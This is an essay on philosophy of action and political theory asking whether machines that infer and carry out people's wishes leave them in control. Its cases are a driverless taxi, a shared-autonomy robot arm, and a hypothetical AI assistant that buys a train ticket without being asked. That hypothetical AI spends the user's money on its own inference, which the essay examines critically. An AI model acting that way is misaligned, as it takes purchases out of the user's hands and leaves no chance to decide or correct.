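# Does a machine that interprets and fulfils a person's wishes leave that person in control?

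## The question and three cases

Many machines now carry out what a person wants without that person operating them. The person may give a short instruction or a rough gesture, or do nothing at all, and the machine works out the rest. Philosophers of action, political philosophers, engineers and researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act in line with people's values) have all asked, in some form, whether a person is in control when a machine responds to what they want.

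A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination in an app, gets in, and touches nothing until she gets out. This is an ordinary way to travel in parts of the United States. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, served 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In October, the company opened its rides to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day.

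In the next case, a man with paralysis has a robot arm on his wheelchair, and a cup and a phone are on the table. He pushes a joystick roughly towards the cup. The arm's software infers which object he wants and combines its own commands with his, supplying the fine movements of reaching and gripping. Engineers call this shared autonomy. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) contrasts it with older arms, whose users had to switch by hand between modes such as "move arm base" and "rotate wrist", because a joystick moves in fewer directions than an arm does. When the goal is uncertain, the software can use Bayesian inference, keeping a probability for each object and revising the probabilities as the user moves the stick. If the cup is on the left and the phone on the right, a push to the left makes the cup more probable and the phone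 less so. Although the arm does most of the moving, a main objective of research on such arms is more self-determination for the user. Most research on human-robot interaction aims instead at more autonomy for the robot, according to *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023), which draws this contrast.

The third case is hypothetical. A woman has an AI assistant with access to her email, calendar and bank card. It works out from her messages and past habits that she wants to visit her sister on a free weekend in May, and it buys the train ticket without being asked. She is delighted when she finds the confirmation, because the trip is exactly what she wanted.

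All three people get what they want, and none of them steers as a driver does. The cases differ in how the machine got its goal. The passenger stated it, the arm's user hinted at it, and the traveller did neither.

### Wish, preference, intention and instruction

A machine might respond to several things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. A wish is what a person wants to happen, whether or not they have said so. A preference is a ranking of options, so someone can prefer the train to the plane without wishing to travel at all.

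An intention adds commitment. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, draw on two philosophers of action to explain this commitment. Michael Bratman held that intentions about the future control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and lead a person to make their other intentions consistent. The traveller can wish both to see her sister and to spend the same weekend at home, but she cannot consistently intend both. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier distinguished intentions by how close they are to action. A person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without yet doing anything about it.

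An instruction is a wish that a person tells the machine to carry out. The taxi passenger has given one. The arm's user has given something less definite. He means the cup, but the joystick transmits only a direction, and the software fills in the object. The traveller has given no instruction and may not have had an intention either. If she was still making up her mind, the assistant acted on a wish before she had turned it into a decision.

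Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, repeats an old joke against calling cars "autonomous", that a truly autonomous car would respond to "Take me to work" by driving to the beach. Fernández Llorca answers that no automated car will ever go against its user's command in this way. But if the passenger would much rather be at the beach, a car that served wishes would drive there, while a car that followed instructions would drive to the office. It is not obvious which car leaves the passenger in control.

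### Who controls the temperature of a room?

Engineers' thinking about control starts from the feedback loop, a cycle of sensing the result, comparing it with the goal and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat is the standard example. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes an office building that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20 °C. On a cold morning the sensor reads 17.5 °C, and the thermostat compares this with the target and switches on the heating. It keeps measuring and switches the heating off once the room is back in range. If somebody opens a window, the same cycle corrects for the draught, provided the heating is powerful enough. If the heating is too weak, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature and the goal is not met, however good the sensor is.

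The thermostat does all the sensing, comparing and switching, so an engineer could fairly say that it controls the temperature. But a person set it to 20 °C, and Chin and colleagues point out that the thermostat sets no goals of its own.

Both answers are easier to accept together if we notice a second, slower loop around the first. The thermostat runs the inner loop. The office manager runs the outer one when she feels chilly, compares that with how she would like to feel, and turns the dial. A clerk who happens to like 20 °C but cannot reach the dial is just as comfortable as the manager but takes part in neither loop.

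The three cases put people at different points in such loops. In the taxi, the car runs the inner loop of steering and braking, while the passenger chooses the destination and can change it if the app allows. The arm's user is more closely involved, watching the hand and pushing the stick the other way if it heads for the phone. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* recommends that users be able to interfere when the robot makes a mistake. The traveller's assistant is more like a thermostat that has no dial and sets its own target by detecting when people put on jumpers. The traveller enters the loop only after the assistant has bought the ticket, and only if she can cancel it.

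### Michon's three levels

"Who is in control?" can also have several true answers because one activity contains several tasks. In 1985 John Michon, writing on the psychology of driving, divided the driver's work into three levels. The strategic level is planning the trip, such as choosing the destination and the route. The tactical level is manoeuvring in traffic, such as overtaking a lorry. The operational level is the moment-to-moment handling of the wheel and pedals. Each level constrains the one beneath it. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes how a strategic plan breaks down into choices of manoeuvre, and then into steering and acceleration. Researchers still use Michon's levels; *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), for instance, uses them to sort theories of how drivers juggle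 tasks.

Michon wrote about cars, but the levels carry over fairly easily to other tasks. The table applies them to the three cases and to a fourth example, a delivery driver, from Chin and colleagues.

| Case | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Passenger chooses the destination, car plans the route | Car | Car |
| Robot arm | User chooses the object, software infers the choice | Mostly the arm (how to approach and grip) | User and arm together |
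| Unasked booking | Assistant chooses whether, when and where to go | Assistant (which train, which fare) | Assistant (filling in the form, paying) |
| Delivery driver | Company sets the route | Driver | Driver |

The passenger decides where the vehicle goes but does none of the driving, while the delivery driver does all of the driving but does not choose the destination. So a person can hold the top level of control without the lower ones, or the reverse.

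The passenger only partly controls even the strategic level. SAE International, the engineering body whose six-level scale of driving automation is the de facto standard, counts four decisions as strategic: whether to go, when, where, and how to get there. The passenger normally leaves the last of these to the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that people who take a taxi, a bus or a train likewise plan to be somewhere at a certain time without committing themselves to a route or a speed. The idea of directing a machine this way is also older than the driverless car. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on remote robots, which introduced "supervisory control", in which a human supervisor sets intermediate goals and the robot achieves some of them by itself. The taxi passenger has even less to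 do than that supervisor, since one goal covers the whole ride.

With the robot arm, the user and the software can share control at a single level. Abbink and colleagues give examples of such sharing at different levels. A driver and an intelligent car share operational control when both apply force to the same steering wheel. The user of a brain-controlled wheelchair and the chair itself share tactical control when both can influence the decision to turn at the next suitable place. The robot arm's user acts at the operational level by pushing a stick, but the software uses the push largely as evidence of which object he wants, which is a strategic matter. If the software's prediction is wrong, his control at the strategic level depends on whether a second push can change it.

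The booking the traveller didn't ask for is the hardest case to fit into the scheme. Fernández Llorca maintains that the user will always determine strategic tasks, and cites SAE's own document in support. But the passage he cites allows that in some vehicles software may select even the destination, "in accordance with purposes defined by the user". The user then defines a purpose rather than naming a place. The traveller has not defined even a purpose, because the assistant inferred it along with everything else. At the moment of purchase she has control at none of the three levels, and her only connection to the outcome is that it matches her wish.

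Researchers disagree about whether holding only the top level amounts to control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio read Michon's scheme as implying that a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and that any one of these is enough. They find this too easy to satisfy, because it would count people as in control while they hold "very loose reins" and their general plans go through processes that they neither understand nor control. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, state a much stricter ideal, in which meaningful control extends to all three levels. The taxi passenger falls short of that ideal even when the ride goes smoothly.

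### Satisfaction, control and responsibility

A person can get what she wants without controlling whether she gets it. Someone who wins a fair lottery gets her wish by chance. Chin and colleagues add the example of the sunrise, which happens every morning whatever anyone does. A person can also be in control and not get what she wants. A taxi passenger who names a restaurant chooses where the taxi goes, even if the restaurant turns out to be closed and she can't have dinner there.

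Responsibility is distinct from both. The taxi passenger decides where the car goes, but according to Fernández Llorca she cannot be held responsible for the driving. A fatal crash in 2016 is a harder case. A Tesla was travelling on "Autopilot", a system that steers and adjusts speed but requires the driver to watch the road constantly. Its sensors missed a lorry crossing its path, and the collision killed the driver. In its defence, Tesla said he had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the brakes would have worked if he had pressed them in time, so in a limited sense he had control to the end. But they cite an earlier analysis in which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven doubt that he was fully morally responsible, since he may not have been properly trained to supervise such a car and the name "Autopilot"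 may have given him a false idea of it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also describe a manufacturer that knows the limits of its system and its drivers, yet gets the drivers to accept all responsibility in the terms and conditions, even though they are badly placed to exercise control.

One of their invented cases separates the three in another way. John is riding home on autopilot when his car reaches the scene of an accident. He knows he ought to stop and help but does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel to drive on. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over by itself. John does not get what he wants and has lost control of the car, but the duty to help was already his.

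### Five answers

Five accounts of control bear on these cases. The most demanding requires direct steering, in which the person's own actions guide the machine continuously or step by step. The political philosopher Philip Pettit requires only that the person's preference be decisive, meaning that it settles the outcome because it is theirs, whatever its content and without depending on anyone's goodwill. Theorists of "meaningful human control" in engineering ethics require that a system's behaviour vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people (tracking) and that some person involved in its design or use understand it and accept responsibility for it (tracing). Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them. On the remaining account, from work on AI alignment, a person is in control as long as they keep the power to correct and stop the machine.

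## The view that control requires steering

On the most demanding of the five accounts, a person controls an outcome only if she acts to bring it about. It is not enough that things turn out as she wants, even if they reliably do. The woman whose assistant bought the train ticket did nothing to bring about the purchase, so on this account she had no control over it.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

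The idea that control requires steering owes much to *The Problem of Action* (1978), in which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen in their bodies. Many philosophers had answered that a movement is an action if the right desires and beliefs caused it. Frankfurt objected that this answer concerns only what happened before the movement, and he looked instead at how the person relates to the movement while it is happening.

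Frankfurt's answer has two steps, which Carter sets out in a paper on his account. A movement is purposive if adjustments along the way would make up for forces that interfere with it. The pupil of an eye meets this condition, since it widens as the light fades. But a mechanism in the body widens the pupil, not the person, so Frankfurt added that the person must guide the movement. He drew the same contrast with a spider, which moves its own legs when it walks, but not when a boy pulls them through the same pattern with strings.

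The traveller's assistant is much like the pupil. It responds to her state, would adjust if the railway cancelled a train, and works to her benefit, but she does not guide it.

Guidance need not take effort, though. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

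Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, defines control in a way that applies directly to machines: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio can make it climb, bank or land. Once it is out of range, he can't make it land even if he wants to, so he has lost control of it even if it happens to come down safely. By this definition, the taxi passenger controls where the taxi goes but not which lane it uses.

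The view also allows a person to steer through somebody else, as a ship's captain does by ordering the helmsman to turn to port. In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tsvibt calls this "transmission", where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The traveller doesn't control her assistant in this way, because she gives it no orders.

She meets Dennett's definition only in a loose sense. A good enough assistant will book whatever trip she wants, but driving something is an activity, and there is nothing for her to do. To get a different ticket, she would have to want a different trip, and people can't usually change what they want at will.

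### Wishes that work by the wrong route

Donald Davidson, a leading defender of the causal theory that Frankfurt attacked, also raised the best-known problem for it. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally.

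Philosophers call such a route from wish to outcome a deviant causal chain. Frankfurt's own example is a man at a party who plans to spill his drink as a signal to his accomplices in a robbery. The plan makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills. He has an intention as well as a wish, but spilling the drink is still not something he does. In both stories the outcome depends on what the person wants, but the person is not in control when it happens. So control requires more than an outcome that depends on a person's wish.

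A rival test of control is whether an action depends on the agent's mental state, regardless of how that state leads to the action. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) makes causal control one of three conditions for free will, alongside having goals and having alternatives to choose from. An agent has causal control over an action if the agent's mental state, such as an intention, is its "difference-making cause". This requires that the agent would not have acted without that mental state, and would have acted in other, similar circumstances in which it was present. List's example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The person would not have raised their arm without the intention to vote yes, and would have raised it in a similar meeting if they had the same intention.

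List wrote the test for an agent's own actions, so applying it to a machine that acts for someone else extends it. The traveller's wish seems to pass. If she had not wanted to see her sister, the assistant would have bought nothing, and in a similar week with the same wish it would have bought a ticket again. A machine that dependably fulfils wishes therefore passes, but some assistants fail, such as one that would have booked the trip anyway to earn a commission from the railway. Its purchase does not depend on her wish. An assistant that overlooks half of her wishes also fails, because a wish does not reliably lead to a purchase.

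But too many other cases also pass List's test. Suppose the climber's nerves are entirely dependable, so that he lets go whenever he has that wish and never otherwise. His wish now makes the difference in List's sense, but he still does not let go intentionally. List might answer that only intentions count and that the climber never formed one, but the man with the drink did form one. The assistant's purchase also varies with its own goal as well as with the traveller's wish, and List argues that an AI system whose goals explain its behaviour in this way could have causal control over what it does. If the traveller and the assistant both pass, the test does not settle which of them is in control, or whether they share control.

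A defender of wish-fulfilling machines has a better reply, which is that the assistant responds to the details of what a person wants. It books the Friday train if she would rather leave on Friday, whereas the shaking hand spills the drink in the same way whatever the details of the man's plan. Christopher Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), considered a case with this kind of fit. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intention from his brain and stimulates his nerves so that his body makes exactly the intended movement. Peacocke denied that the man acts intentionally, because his intention produces the movement through another person's intentions.

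John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), stated the condition in terms of feedback. If anyone's mind receives the signals used to correct the movement, it must be the agent's own. The traveller would fail such a condition, because the assistant does the checking and correcting.

A more ordinary reason to insist on steering, and perhaps the most persuasive, is that people have many wishes they decide not to act on. A tired employee might want to send her manager a rude email. Having to write and send it herself gives her a chance to reconsider, while an assistant that responded to the wish itself would already have sent it. A designer could tell the assistant to act only on wishes that the employee endorses on reflection, but the assistant would then be judging which wishes those are.

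### Nozick's result machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. One reason Nozick gave against plugging in was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He then imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. The results would be real, but the user would not have written the novel or mended the neighbour's fence that the machine produced or repaired. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

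The results still depend on the user, since they are the ones that this particular person would have brought about. But the user no longer brings them about, which makes the example useful to anyone who thinks that control is an activity. It is not clear, though, that the user has lost control. Few people feel that a dishwasher has taken away their control over the dishes. They would mind having a machine write their novel, because writing was part of what they wanted. The traveller wanted to see her sister and may not have cared who bought the ticket. Nozick gives a good reason to think that a life of results alone would lack something valuable. The claim that it would also lack control needs a further argument, and Amartya Sen held that people can have an "indirect liberty" over results that others bring about.

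### Are prompts enough to make someone an author?

American law gives copyright only to human authors, so the U.S. Copyright Office has had to consider whether someone who types a prompt (a description of the picture they want) into an image generator counts as the picture's author. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors of the output.

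The Office started from cases about people. An organisation that commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions did not become its author. But a plaintiff who directed a printer's work on a set of maps in specific detail was their author, because the printer did little more than transcribe. The person who gives the directions can be the author only if carrying them out is "rote or mechanical transcription".

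In the Office's view, image generators do much more than transcribe. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and gave a long list of instructions about lighting and style. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the Office had also requested. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt did not mention, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, the new picture showed a very different cat.

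According to the Office, a user who revises a prompt and resubmits it is "re-rolling" the dice, which yields more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The Office also considers the hours spent irrelevant, because copyright protects originality, not labour. Nor does it think that choosing a favourite picture makes the user its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais had offered the Office the analogy of someone who goes into a gallery looking for an elephant at sunset and finds a painting that fits. Finding the painting does not make that person its author.

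Several commenters disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person who gives instructions detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. An association of Christian publishers compared a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. Others pointed to Jackson Pollock, who did not control exactly where his paint landed, and to wildlife photographers, who can set up a fixed camera without knowing when an animal will walk into the frame. Pollock and the photographers resemble the coasting driver because they let a natural process produce part of the result.

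The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of the paint and applied it himself, while the photographer chooses the angle, location and exposure. It said that the degree of human control matters, not whether the outcome is predictable. That seems right but incomplete, because a user who compares each picture with the one she has in mind and changes the prompt to close the gap is running a feedback loop of her own. Whether her changes steer the system or only roll the dice again depends on how the software works. The dice comparison would fail for a generator that altered exactly what she asked it to alter and left the rest alone. The Office accepts that a different conclusion may be called for if users gain more control over the details, but adds that automatic rewriting of prompts could instead support its current conclusion.

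Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, which left in place a 2025 appeal ruling that a work needs a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had given prompts to his AI system. But his copyright application described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm", and the trial court held that, on his own account, he had played no role in generating it. The case therefore did not decide how much prompting would make a person the author.

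*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado, is more relevant. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the picture won first prize at the Colorado State Fair. He likens the generator to a camera, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and cites an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and chose among the results but did not control the visual elements. It adds that the Office would have registered the changes he later made by hand in Photoshop if he had given up his claim to the rest. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

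### How much readiness is enough?

If the coasting driver is in control, the strict version of the view, that a person must be steering at the time, is false. A defender has to say instead that control requires readiness to steer, and specify how ready a person must be.

Suppose the driver reads a newspaper on the way down and looks up once a minute. At 50 km/h the car covers more than 800 metres between glances, so he could easily see a bend too late to take it. A minute's inattention would not matter to the traveller if she could cancel her ticket free of charge within a day. How alert a person must be therefore depends on how fast things can go wrong and how hard they are to undo. In the original story the traveller was not ready to step in, because she did not know about the purchase until she found the confirmation. If the assistant had shown her its plan and waited an hour before paying,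 her silence would have been more like the driver leaving the brake alone.

Readiness to intervene also requires working equipment. If a car's brakes and steering have failed without the driver's knowledge, and the car rolls safely down a straight road anyway, then by Frankfurt's standard the driver was not guiding it, because he could not have intervened effectively. It may seem odd that a fault with no effect on the car's path could decide whether he was guiding it. Ezio Di Nucci argues that this standard, which Frankfurt set out in 1978, is incompatible with Frankfurt's own 1969 paper. That paper describes a man who decides for himself to do something, unaware that somebody else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. The other person's unused power to interfere therefore didn't affect the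 man's responsibility, whereas the 1978 standard makes guidance depend on the driver's power to intervene, even if he never uses it.

The 1978 position seems better when applied to machines. A cancel button that isn't connected to anything gives the traveller no control over her assistant, even if she never has a reason to press it.

Even a working cancel button gives the traveller less control than the driver has. He can correct the car's course by a little or a lot, while she can only accept or reject the assistant's proposal, much like the user of an image generator choosing among finished pictures. The assistant has also chosen the weekend, the train and the fare for her, whereas gravity makes no choices for the driver. On Dennett's definition, control depends on how many of the machine's normal states a person can bring about. With the button alone, she can have this ticket or no ticket.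 If she can also ask for a later train or a different weekend, and the assistant does as she asks, her control is much closer to the driver's.

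## The view that it is enough for a person's preference to decide

On a more permissive view than the steering account, the traveller is in control of the ticket purchase if her preference decides what happens, even though the assistant does all the work. This view grew out of a dispute among economists and philosophers about what liberty is, which began with a short proof by the economist Amartya Sen.

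### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Sen proved that no method for combining individual people's preferences into a ranking for a whole society can meet three conditions at once. The first is that the method works whatever preferences people have. The second is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks that outcome higher. The third is that at least two people each have some matter in their own personal sphere, such as what they read, on which their own preference determines the society's ranking.

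His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man, whom Sen called Lewd, would most like the prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, so "nobody" should rank above "the prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" should rank above "nobody". But both men would rather the prude read it than Lewd, so "the prude" should rank above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

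Several critics thought that Sen had misdescribed liberty. Robert Nozick held that people's rights rule out some options and society then chooses among the rest, so each man decides whether to read the book. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, likewise argued that the theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty and that a defence Sen published in 1983 fails.

Part of the dispute was over the word "decisive". Pettit (2001) distinguishes two readings of it in *Capability and Freedom*. On the narrow reading, a person is decisive between A and B only if she can choose between them. On the broad reading, she is also decisive if what she *would* have chosen, given the choice, determines which of them happens. Sen's theorem holds on either reading, but he defended the broad one.

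### The unconscious patient

In his 1983 defence, Sen describes an unconscious patient who can't choose anything. Her doctors know that she would prefer to avoid a certain treatment, so they withhold it, even though they think it would improve her chances of recovery. Sen held that this serves her liberty, and he called it indirect liberty because other people do the acting.

If the patient had signed a refusal of the treatment, a defender of the steering view could say that she had steered the doctors in advance, as a captain steers by giving an order to the helmsman. The difference between the two views is clearer if she never said anything and the doctors know her preference from the way she has lived.

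Sen kept the word "control" for people who choose, and did not apply it to the patient. He wrote that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", and would say that the patient has liberty without control. Pettit extends the word, so that a preference can itself be in control of what happens. They agree about what the doctors should do, so they differ partly over words. But in Pettit's usage, a preference is in control only if the outcome is "robustly connected" with it, and most of his account concerns what that connection requires.

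He uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose. So if the tired employee would not have chosen to send her rude email, an assistant that sent it would fulfil her wish but go against her preference. This partly answers the worry that a machine would act on wishes people decide against.

### What makes a preference decisive

The person must get what she prefers *because* she prefers it. Getting it every time is not enough. Suppose that a fault in the railway's computer sends everyone in the traveller's town a free ticket to the town where her sister lives. She gets the trip she wants, but her preference did not cause this.

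Pettit allows the connection to come about in several ways. People who act for someone may follow what she tells them now or told them earlier. They may guess at her preference, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. They may even follow the preferences of somebody like her, provided that she goes along with this only because it gets her what she prefers. The traveller's assistant guesses, so it could qualify if the traveller can dismiss it when it guesses badly.

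The man at the party who means to spill his drink, and whose nerves make him spill it, is an awkward case for this view. If his nerves reliably enough produced the outcome he preferred, his preference would settle whether the drink spilled, although he would not have spilled it intentionally. Pettit can accept this result because he is asking whether a person is free with regard to an outcome, not whether she performs an action.

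To be decisive, a preference must also settle the matter whichever way it goes, so that a person who prefers A gets A but would get B if she preferred B. The argument for this condition draws on Isaiah Berlin and concerns a prisoner who would rather be out of prison. If getting what he preferred were enough to make him free, he could free himself without leaving his cell, by coming to like prison. But the door would still be locked if he changed his mind. Pettit concedes that in ordinary speech we might say the contented man stays in prison freely. He denies that this counts as freedom, since it lasts only as long as the man happens to want the one thing he can have.

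Sen also insisted on this condition, partly because economists so often ignore it. In the standard theory of the consumer, a range of affordable goods is worth only as much as the best option in it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that if everything but the consumer's favourite became unavailable, by that theory she would be exactly as well off as before. Sen thinks it is open to argument whether the loss harms her interests, but even if it does not, it does not follow that she is as free as she was.

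Machines usually meet this condition only to a degree. A taxi app, for example, lets the passenger's preference decide the destination only within its service area. Pettit sets no exact limit on how hard an option can be to reach before a person stops being free to take it, and leaves that to judgement or stipulation.

Pettit adds to Sen's account the condition that getting what one prefers must not depend on anyone's favour. Someone may be able to get A or B as she prefers, but only because a more powerful person lets her. Pettit's argument, which has the same form as the one about prison, concerns a servant whose master thwarts him at every turn because he refuses to flatter. If freedom could rest on favour, the servant could free himself by learning to flatter, or by getting better at hiding what he is doing. Pettit thinks this plainly would not make him free. He also argues from the meaning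 of "decisive" that a preference which takes effect only with someone else's permission does not settle anything by itself.

Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get generous supplies of food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and flights to foreign hospitals. Nobody has to accept any of it, so each subject's preference decides whether she goes to a class or sees a doctor. Even if the ruler will very probably go on giving, Pettit denies that the subjects are free in these matters, because nothing binds the ruler to continue.

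Something is wrong in that country, but it is less clear that the subjects lack control. A subject who wants to see a doctor today sees one. A critic could say that she has control but lacks security, and Sen seems to have held a similar view. Begon (2015) reports in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that Sen described a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants because willing volunteers always help her, and that he did not distinguish her freedom from that of a woman whose servants must obey her. Begon sides with Pettit, because the volunteers' goodwill may run out and because people who have to seek goodwill do not get the respect due to them as agents.

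Much depends on how far ahead the woman is trying to control things. If she wants to go out this minute and the volunteer is at the door, a willing volunteer is as useful to her as a servant who is obliged to help. If she is deciding whether to take a job on the other side of town, she needs to know that she can get there next month, and her preference doesn't guarantee that if the volunteers can change their minds. So the critic is right about single occasions, and Pettit's condition matters more the further ahead a person plans.

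Begon adds in a footnote that machines could replace the servants in Sen's example. A machine has no goodwill to lose, although the company behind it may be able to withdraw the service.

Pettit's condition comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought which holds that a person is unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never uses it. The condition is compatible with Frankfurt's 1969 paper, which implies that another person's unused power to interfere does not affect a man's responsibility. A person can be unfree in the republican sense and still be fully responsible for a choice that someone else could have blocked.

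### Four ways to get a cup of tea

A small example shows how the conditions differ. Every afternoon a robot in a care home offers a resident tea or coffee. She prefers tea, says so, and gets tea. The table gives four ways this could happen.

| Why she gets tea | Does she get it because she prefers it? | Would she get coffee if she preferred that? | Is she independent of anyone's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
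| Luck: the robot ignores her answer and picks a drink at random | No | Only by chance | Yes, but her preference decides nothing |
| Only tea is ever served: she gets tea if she asks for it, and nothing if she asks for coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| A kind owner: the robot brings either drink, but the home's owner disapproves of coffee and allows it only because he is fond of her | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decisive preference: the robot brings either drink, and her contract obliges the home to provide both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

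She enjoys the same tea in every row, so a survey of residents' satisfaction would give the same result for each. To learn whether she was in control, an inspector would have to find out what happens when she asks for coffee, and who could stop it.

Pettit suspected that, in practice, people cannot be independent of favour unless they also have real alternatives. Anyone who can stop them from refusing a benefit can presumably also withhold it, so they must keep that person's goodwill. The kitchen that serves only tea is an exception if it has nothing else in stock and nobody decided to limit the choice. Machines produce many such exceptions. If a robot arm's software recognises the cup but not the phone, the user can get the cup when he wants it but cannot get the phone, and neither depends on anyone's favour.

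In the last row, the robot does not have to ask. It may have learnt that she drinks tea on most days and coffee when her son visits. As long as it would also notice a change in her tastes, her preference decides which drink she gets, even though she says nothing.

### Control from the background

Suppose instead that the home serves everyone tea at four o'clock, and the robot has no information about what this resident likes. She is content because she prefers tea. Her preference ordinarily has no influence on what the robot brings, but if she went off tea, she would complain and the home would change her order. Pettit calls this virtual control.

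Frankfurt's coasting driver is in a similar position, except that he would correct the car himself, while the resident relies on the home to act. Pettit's later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) treats whether control is active or virtual as independent of whether it is direct or indirect. In those terms, the coasting driver has direct, virtual control, a diner ordering from a waiter has indirect, active control, and the resident has indirect, virtual control over her four o'clock tea.

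Virtual control depends on how well the process for changing things works. The resident has to notice what she is getting and be able to object, and the home has to respond. If complaints go to an inbox that nobody reads, the tea may suit her for years without her having any control over it. She is then like the clerk who happens to like an office at 20 °C but can't reach the thermostat.

### Cohen's objections

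The philosopher G. A. Cohen doubted that much of what Amartya Sen called freedom was freedom. Sen's capability approach judges a society by what its members are really able to do and be, such as to be well fed or to move about freely. Sen was willing to say that ridding a region of malaria makes its people freer, since they do not want malaria. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), Cohen objected that this stretches the word. For Cohen, real freedom is genuine control over one's life. People who escape malaria because of what others did have something they want, but they did not control whether they got it.

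A year earlier Cohen had made the opposite objection, that if a capability is the power to get things for oneself, Sen attaches too much importance to activity. A baby gets nourishment from food without exercising any capability, and an adult can get it from a drip. Cohen called Sen's ideal of life "athletic". Olsaretti (2005) summarizes the two objections as a dilemma in which Sen either defines freedom too broadly or gives an implausibly active picture of well-being.

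Pettit replies to the charge of athleticism that Cohen has confused decisive preference with decisive choice. A person's preference can be decisive even while she lies in bed, if other people reliably do what she would have chosen. Pettit thinks this kind of freedom is attractive because it gives a person security, since it doesn't depend on her wanting the right things or pleasing the right people.

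Pettit says he will not try to defend Sen in general against the complaint that Sen mistakes satisfaction for freedom, but he does defend one of Sen's examples. Sen had written that the police serve his liberty when they prevent street crime, because he does not want to be mugged, even though the police are in control. Cohen might call that a lucky match between what the police do and what Sen wants. Pettit answers that it isn't luck, because the police act on a preference that citizens share, and the citizens would force the police to change if they stopped acting on it.

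This works better for citizens as a body than for any one of them. If a single citizen came to prefer lawless streets, the police would carry on as before, so her preference does not decide whether the streets are policed. Pettit partly concedes this when he describes the freedom in such cases as modest and collective. The same is true of a machine designed around what most people like. A self-driving taxi that drives gently because most passengers prefer it will suit the typical passenger, but a passenger who is late for a train can't make it hurry.

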